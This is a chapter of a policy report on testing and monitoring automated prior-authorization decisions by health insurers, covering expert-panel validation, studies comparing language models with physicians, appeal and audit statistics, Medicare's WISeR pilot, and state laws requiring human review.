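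Optum uses the word "validation" differently, to mean expert review of draft criteria. When it wrote criteria for frailty, it sent the drafts to geriatricians, emergency physicians and internists for "external feedback and validation". Reviewers can spot a bad clause by reading a draft, but they have to try the criteria on patients' records to tell how many people would be wrongly refused. Optum and MCG may have run such tests privately. A payer that licenses their criteria could ask for the results, or run its own test for the services it reviews most.

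### Language models where experts agree and where they don't

Researchers have begun to compare language models with experts in a similar way. One of the more careful studies, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026), used a Delphi survey to ask 23 experts what an AI system should value when it teaches. The experts rated 48 principles from 1 to 9. A principle reached consensus if at least 70% of its ratings were 8 or 9 and the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than one point. In the main rating round, 29 principles reached consensus, including all seven on how people learn and none of the four on emotions.

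Autenrieth then wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose one scenario from every possible pair of the 144, ten times per pair. Its choices were very consistent, with only 22 of 10,000 sampled triples being circular, meaning that the model preferred the first scenario to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Where the experts had reached consensus, the model's choices mostly matched their judgment.

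It was just as decisive where the experts had not agreed. Scenarios about emotions won 60% of their comparisons, more than those on any other topic, although emotions divided the experts most. In a follow-up question, only 6% of the experts wanted AI to give students emotional support directly. The rest split evenly between wanting AI to refer students to a person and wanting it to do either, depending on the situation.

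Autenrieth concludes that the model departs from expert opinion precisely where experts disagree. This is partly true by definition, since any firm position on a divided question departs from some experts' views. The 60% figure is also rough, because it includes the scenarios written to contradict the principles. The study tested only one model, in German. Its design is still worth copying, because it reports contested items separately instead of averaging them into a single score.

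Chandak and colleagues found the same decisiveness in models answering medical questions. Each of their 50 dilemmas offers two medically reasonable choices, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go. Twenty-five physicians answered all 50, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.24. In 24 cases, neither choice got more than 70% of the votes. The researchers ran each case ten times on each of 12 models. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases.

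The models' answers to repeated questions also varied no more on the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between this variation and the physicians' disagreement averaged almost exactly zero. A payer therefore needs the panel to find its contested cases, because it cannot identify them by asking one model the same question repeatedly. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range of the individual physicians', but a physician with unusual priorities affects only that physician's patients, whereas a payer's model would apply its own to every request.

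### How much agreement a score can show

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria. To check its automatic grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether sample answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. OpenAI's own figures put agreement between physicians at 55–75%, and agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1, the model that did the grading, in the same range. (The lower range probably comes from a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.)

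The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance alone. Their 77.5% agreement therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

Disagreement among experts limits how high a system can score. Suppose a payer scores systems against the answers of one physician, who agrees with most of the profession 85% of the time. A system that always matched the majority would score 85%. One that matched it 90% of the time would score about 78% (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15), if its errors were unrelated to the physician's. The ten-point difference between the systems would shrink to seven. A system that scored 95% would be fitted to that physician's habits or would have had access to the test answers.

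The result of a test can depend more on which physician judged the cases than on which system is tested. In *ACSC Indicator*, three experienced specialists in internal medicine judged whether 82 hospital admissions for high blood pressure had been avoidable. The first said 33% were, the second 6% and the third 27%. A system that called 30% avoidable would look about right to the first physician and far too strict to the second.

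A panel gives more consistent answers than one physician, but panels also disagree with each other, as the hysterectomy ratings showed. If a second panel rated some of the payer's test cases and agreed with the first on 86% of them, it would match the first panel as often as Systems A and B do. The payer would then learn more by studying whether the systems err toward approval or denial than by trying to raise their overall scores.

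Better case files can reduce some of the disagreement. On HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on about 13% otherwise. They disagreed no more often on questions where medicine is unsettled than on clear ones, but they were judging chatbots' answers, not choosing care, so they may still disagree about unsettled treatments. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is the easiest cause to remove. Before labelling a case uncertain, a payer should therefore ask the panellists whether another fact would have settled it.

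A payer that saves money by having a language model rate the test cases instead of a panel would have to check the model against clinicians on the task in question. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as judges on five clinical tasks and compared their agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. No model matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 74% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28–30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a payer would still have to check them.

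### Test cases that go stale or leak

When a new trial overturns a panel's rating, a correct decision based on the new evidence counts as an error in the test. The panel should therefore re-rate the affected cases before the payer runs the test again.

Test cases can also end up in a model's training data. Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas and HealthBench's physician judgements are both public, so later models may have been trained on them, and a high score could then reflect memorisation. A payer can check for this by changing a decisive fact in a published case. If the model still gives the original answer, it may have memorised that answer, or it may not be using the changed fact.

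Private cases can also leak into the software's design, but more slowly. If the payer's engineers run the same 340 cases after every change to the software and fix whatever went wrong, the score will rise even if the system handles new patients no better. The payer can avoid this by giving the engineers only some of the cases and withholding the rest until the final test. Once the engineers have seen those results, the payer needs new cases for the next version.

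## Monitoring denials, appeals and human review

A system that did well on expert-rated cases can still make errors on real requests, because the vendor may update the software or staff may load the wrong criteria. The payer cannot convene a panel for every request, so it must look for errors in the records from ordinary use. Most of these records show how often people objected to a decision rather than how often it was wrong.

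### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rate | A sudden change, or a payer far out of line with others | Different patients or services; doctors who have stopped asking |
| Change after a software release | A fault in the new version | A new edition of the criteria in the same month |
| Overturn rate | Kinds of denial that rarely survive a second look | Who chooses to appeal; documents that arrived late |
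| Complaints | Problems that nobody thought to measure, such as blank letters | News coverage; how easy it is to complain |
| Random re-review | The share of decisions that are wrong | The standard the re-reviewers apply |

Suppose a payer handles 2,000 requests a month, and its denial rate rises from 10% to 13% after a software release. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but sicker patients or new criteria could have caused the rise. The payer can test whether the software is responsible by running the same month's requests through both versions. Clinicians can then review any requests that the new version denies but the old one approved.

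A steady denial rate is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. According to MACPAC, states may notice that a Medicaid plan has automated its decisions only if figures such as the denial rate change considerably. Software that copied the habits of overly strict reviewers would leave the denial rate unchanged.

Appeals and complaints reveal wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals, since nobody appeals an approval. To find out whether its system has become too lenient, a payer has to re-review some approvals as well.

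### The denials that nobody appeals

Suppose a payer issues 10,000 denials in a year. Patients appeal 1,000 of them, and reviewers reverse 800. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reverse, is 80%. As with the disputed 90% figure for nH Predict, the share of all denials that were wrong could still lie anywhere between two extremes, even if every appeal reached the right result:

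- 8%, if all 9,000 unappealed denials were right (800 of 10,000);
- 98%, if all 9,000 were wrong (9,800 of 10,000).

Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of denied requests in Medicare Advantage in 2023 and 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF.

People who appeal are more likely than other denied patients to have a clear case and a doctor with time to write letters, so an 80% overturn rate probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong. But some very ill patients give up on strong cases, so the payer cannot assume that unappealed denials were right.

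The overturn rate can also fall when patients are better off. If the payer made appeals simpler, 3,000 patients might appeal and 1,200 might win. The rate would drop from 80% to 40%, although 400 more patients would have won coverage. A payer that decides its own internal appeals can lower the rate further by refusing to reverse any denials. And a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake, because the clinician may have supplied a missing test result.

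A random audit avoids most of these problems. Suppose independent clinicians re-review 400 of the 10,000 denials, drawn at random, and find 60 wrong. That is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The payer can therefore estimate that between 1,150 and 1,850 of the year's denials were wrong. Since appeals have already corrected 800, the best estimate is that about 700 wrong denials remain among the 9,000 that nobody appealed.

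If the payer trusts the appeal results, it can get a more precise estimate by drawing all 400 cases from the 9,000 denials that nobody has yet reconsidered. The margin of error for the year's denials as a whole then shrinks to about 2.4 percentage points, and all the reviews go to patients who have not yet had one.

### Federal investigators and Medicare Advantage denials

In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published an audit of 250 prior authorization denials, randomly sampled from those that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. In a second sample of 250 refusals to pay for care already given, 18% of the claims met the rules. The margin of error for each figure is roughly four or five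 percentage points.

The 13% and KFF's 80% do not conflict. The inspector general sampled all denials, while KFF's figure covers only the ones that somebody appealed.

Some of the wrong denials came from insurers' internal criteria, which added conditions that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. CMS restricted such criteria the following year. In other cases, the insurer asked for documents already in the patient's file. The audit used Medicare's coverage rules as its standard, so it would not have counted a denial as wrong if those rules were stricter than clinicians' judgement.

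MACPAC cites a 2024 Senate subcommittee finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the insurer automated parts of its review. The lawsuit described earlier concerns UnitedHealthcare's use of nH Predict for this type of care.

A doubling is a good reason to investigate, but the pandemic also changed which patients went to nursing facilities in those years. Investigators would need a random sample of denials from before and after the change to tell whether the additional denials were wrong. MACPAC notes that no study has yet compared rates of wrongful denial with and without automation.

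### Predicting which denials an outside reviewer would reverse

Random audits use a lot of clinicians' time, so a regulator may want to know which denials to examine first. Mike Gartner, who compiled the *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, trained models to help with this. The corpus contains 8,311 documents, including laws, contracts, medical guidelines and summaries of past appeals. Given a short description of a denial, a model predicts whether an independent external reviewer would uphold it or reverse it at least in part, or labels the description as too limited to tell.

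The examples come from appeal databases in New York and California. Their summaries often reveal the outcome, so a model trained on them would learn to recognise a decision instead of predicting one. Gartner therefore marked by hand the passages that a patient could have written before appealing, so that only this background could be extracted.

For some groups of denials, the outcome of a review is easy to forecast. Under state-regulated commercial plans in California, reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials for Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug. A regulator could reasonably start by reviewing the Harvoni denials that nobody appealed.

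But the forecasts cannot fill the gap between 8% and 98%, because the models were trained only on appealed cases. The models may also lack the contract or the relevant law, and Gartner accepts that some descriptions have no correct answer without them. Gartner treats low overturn rates as a sign that insurers and outside reviewers agree, but the rates could also be low because patients with good cases gave up before reaching an outside reviewer.

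### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

The argument over Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot depends on these kinds of signal. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) announced it as a six-year effort to reduce fraud, waste and abuse in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. The pilot began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

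The first year of Medicare's WISeR model covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) counted about 207,500 people in the model's six states who received at least one of the originally selected services in 2024.

One private technology company handles each state. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, describes the process:

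1. The doctor either requests approval in advance or treats the patient first and has the claim reviewed before payment.
2. The company compares the patient's records with Medicare's existing requirements.
3. If it refuses, the contractor that processes Medicare claims in that region denies payment.
4. The doctor can resubmit an advance request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A denied claim can go to appeal.

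Resubmission helps patients, but it makes the overturn rate less informative, because a mistake the company corrects after resubmission never becomes an appeal.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, while the regional contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. The share can reach 20% of the savings, according to a figure from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At that rate, a company would earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 service if the refusal stands.

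To guard against unjustified denials, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial and audits decisions against Medicare's criteria. It can cut a company's pay or remove the company from the pilot. A company also loses its payment for any denial overturned on appeal. Doctors with high approval rates may eventually earn an exemption from review.

The financial safeguards look weak. EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A company that lost 10% could make up the loss by increasing the number of denials that stand by about 11% (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Losing payment after an appeal matters little if few people appeal. In the hypothetical example of 10,000 denials, the company would still be paid for 9,200, assuming that doctors did not get any approved by resubmitting. The threat of removal may be a stronger deterrent, but only if CMS audits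 enough denials to detect the bad ones.

### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. About 1,000 pages were released in September (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*) and more than 800 others in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

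The October pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) summarises the letters and the replies.

| Company and state | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility; said it had resolved most of the causes |
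| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start; said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denial | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | A portal that still did not work after a one-month extension | None in the release |

The companies were supposed to answer within three days. One status report that EFF cites describes a request that had waited 83 days.

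The denial figures are harder to interpret. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. By comparison, Medicare Advantage plans approved 92% of requests at least in part, according to Healthcare Dive. But CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a fair reviewer would probably refuse them more often than ordinary services. Doctors were also learning a new process, and some refusals may reflect missing paperwork. If a doctor sent the same request three times, the count might include three denials for one patient.

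Low denial rates can be just as misleading. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A denial rate of zero in that period would have been no evidence of the quality of its criteria or its AI.

### What the records do not show about harm

Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients had cried in pain while waiting for answers. Some of those patients needed vertebral augmentation, a treatment for spinal fractures. SIR's *What is WISeR?* describes the procedure as well supported by research. SIR, a society of specialists who perform it, also wrote to CMS with concerns about prior authorization itself and the pilot's effect on patients. Its members earn money from the procedure, which is a reason to check their view of it against a mixed panel's.

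Hanson describes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received in about two weeks. Tahir interviewed an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours traveling for one injection because he had not known he needed approval.

These accounts are good evidence that delays prolonged some patients' pain, but they do not show how many patients lost care they needed or ended up in worse health. Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not trace what happened to individual patients. Hospitals and doctors who dislike the programme may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

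A study in *JAMA*, summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, measured the effect on care more systematically. The researchers used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15%, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the decline.

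This method also identifies patients whose doctors never made a request, whom denial counts miss. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot show whether those patients needed the treatment.

The decline in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. If doctors were getting the same kinds of patients approved once they understood the forms, some of the injections forgone in the first quarter had met the criteria all along. Doctors may also have learned to write what reviewers wanted to read. Clinicians would have to re-review a random sample of records to find out how far each explanation holds.

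The records also don't show how the AI works. The EFF lawsuit seeks any tests for accuracy and bias, and little is known about the data used to train the systems. Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for more information in June.

### CMS's defence and the dispute in Congress

CMS says that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers or what doctors must document, and only moves the request for those documents earlier. According to Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, CMS also says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay.

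A criterion's effect can change even when its text stays the same. Before WISeR, regional contractors examined only a small percentage of claims before payment, so doctors could often treat a patient without anyone checking whether the case met Medicare's rules. Under WISeR, a company examines every request for the listed services. This catches more waste if the rules are sound, but a rule that is too strict now affects far more patients.

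In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS's announcement of the WISeR pilot was legally a rule, partly because closer review could change decisions on claims. CMS should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the announcement was only guidance. GAO did not decide whether the pilot was good policy, but its finding opened the way to a fast-track repeal, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains.

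On July 16, senators voted 46–50 against taking up the repeal. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) described it as a party-line vote. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on WISeR funding in a spending bill, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could end the pilot or continue it. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. CMS has meanwhile considered expanding WISeR to cancer treatment, air ambulances and medications with no publicly available coverage criteria, according to a planning document that EFF obtained. Doctors could not check denials of those medications against any published rule.

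### Laws that require a human reviewer

Like CMS, many states rely on human review to prevent wrongful denials. According to MACPAC, seven states had passed laws on automation in prior authorization by December 2025, and six of them (Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas) required a person to review every adverse decision. Under California's law, SB 1120, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care on medical grounds. The law also requires automated tools to use the patient's own clinical information, not only data about groups.

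The California, Illinois and Texas laws cover hand-written rules as well as AI, so they would apply to Encodings A and B. The Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska laws cover only AI, although a simple if-then rule can deny care just as wrongly. Four of the states let officials audit the tools on request. All seven laws rest on the states' authority over commercial health plans, which generally does not extend to self-insured employers.

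The federal government could weaken these laws. The Trump administration has ordered officials to identify and act against state AI regulations it considers onerous, and has asked Congress to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a successful lawsuit could block one. As of MACPAC's June report, Congress had passed no law on automation in prior authorization.

MACPAC made four recommendations for Medicaid that month:

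1. CMS should make clear that a person with suitable expertise must authorize every denial or reduction of care by a managed care plan, including those that software proposes.
2. CMS should extend the same requirement to Medicaid programmes that states run directly.
3. CMS should explain how states can use their existing reviews of health plans to monitor automation.
4. States should require plans to disclose how they use, test and supervise automated tools.

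The fourth recommendation would probably help outsiders most, since plans often cite intellectual property when advocates ask to examine their tools. One advocate told MACPAC about a coding error in a state's algorithm that had led to denials for many people. A reviewer who saw one request at a time might never have noticed the error.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Requiring human review does not by itself set how much review the human must do. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. According to the report, a system called PxDx flagged claims in which the procedure did not match an accepted diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

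Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was a simple matching tool for paying claims faster and did not use AI. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But a patient can receive a large bill, and a clinician who expects refusals may stop offering the test.

The review time alone does not show whether the decisions were wrong. A doctor needs little time to confirm a match when a plan validly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, but 1.2 seconds is too short to find anything in the patient's record that might justify an exception. Whether the quick refusals were acceptable therefore depends on whether the list of accepted diagnoses was right, which the doctor signing the batch could not check.

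A payer can test its reviewers more directly by adding to their usual cases some requests that a panel has already judged appropriate but the software proposes to deny. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 150 are wrong, and the test shows that reviewers catch 30% of such errors. They would correct about 45 denials, leaving about 105 patients with wrong denials signed by a doctor. The payer should not tell reviewers which requests it has added, because they may take more care with those than usual.

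### Reviewers who must follow the same criterion

Even a careful reviewer cannot correct a criterion that the payer requires them to follow. In the residential case, a doctor who reads the whole file will find that the patient has not had the trial of intensive outpatient treatment that the policy team added as a condition, and will confirm the denial. A second doctor on an internal appeal will do the same. The payer would comply with a law requiring human review, even though the condition may be stricter than professional consensus.

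The audit described earlier can separate the two kinds of error if the auditors judge, for each case, whether the decision followed the criterion and whether the plan owed coverage. Suppose the 60 wrong denials divide as follows.

| Why the denial was wrong | Number | Share of the 400 | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software or reviewer misapplied the criterion | 20 | 5% | Any careful reviewer |
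| The criterion was stricter than the plan's terms allowed | 40 | 10% | Someone with authority over the criterion |

If the payer asked only the first question, it would report an error rate of 5% and miss two-thirds of the wrong denials. United Behavioral Health's audits measured whether reviewers applied its guidelines consistently, so they had this limitation.

Auditors should also ask whether a panel would have considered the care appropriate, and record the answer separately. Some denials will be clinically regrettable but correct under the contract. These are not payer errors, but an employer might want to know about them before renewing the plan.

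MACPAC's study does not fill this gap because it examined software that decides requests. MACPAC says it did not study automation used to define clinical criteria. Its recommendations would therefore make a qualified person responsible for each denial but give no one new power to change the criterion. CMS, however, has told Medicare Advantage plans that they may not use AI to shift coverage criteria over time. A plan could break that rule unintentionally by retraining a model on its own recent denials.

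### Who should be able to reopen the criterion

When an external reviewer reverses a denial, the decision usually changes the result for that patient but leaves the criterion in place. Payers therefore need a separate procedure for reopening the criterion, with triggers that they set before any dispute begins. The thresholds below are examples.

| Who can reopen it | Trigger | First step |
|---|---|---|
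| The payer's reviewers | Three reviewers in a quarter report that one clause made them deny care they would have approved | Compare the clause with professional standards |
| Patients and clinicians | An external reviewer rejects the clause itself, not just how the payer applied it | Look for other patients denied under that clause |
| Independent auditors | The criterion causes more than 5% of denials to be wrong, even at the low end of the margin of error | Stop automatic use of the clause |
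| Engineers | A new version changes more than 1% of decisions on old requests | Delay the release until clinicians have examined the changes |
| The specialty society or rating panel | A new guideline or an important trial | Re-rate the affected cases |
| Members and employers who fund the plan | Spending rises by more than they agreed to | Renegotiate how to weigh wrong denials against wrong approvals |
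| Regulators | The same clause produces reversals at several payers | Require each payer to justify it |

In the example, 10% of the audited denials were wrong because of the criterion, with a margin of error of about three points. The low end of that range is 7%, which is high enough for the auditors to reopen the criterion. With a sample of only 50 denials, the margin would be about eight points and the low end about 2%, so the auditors could not reopen the criterion even though it might be just as bad. The payer should therefore set the audit's sample size along with the threshold.

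The medical policy team wrote the added condition, so it should not decide the outcome alone. Clinicians from outside the payer should judge whether intensive outpatient treatment has to come first. Lawyers can advise on whether the contract permits the condition, and patients and premium payers can negotiate how much extra spending is acceptable to avoid a relapse. The payer's finance staff can estimate that spending, but they should not be able to veto a clinical finding, as United Behavioral Health's finance staff did when the company considered the ASAM Criteria.

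While a condition is in dispute, the payer could send each request that fails only that condition to a clinician with authority to approve it anyway. If the payer later drops the condition, it can search its records for everyone whose request failed for that reason alone and offer them a new decision. To make this search possible, the software has to start recording which conditions each request fails before the first denial.
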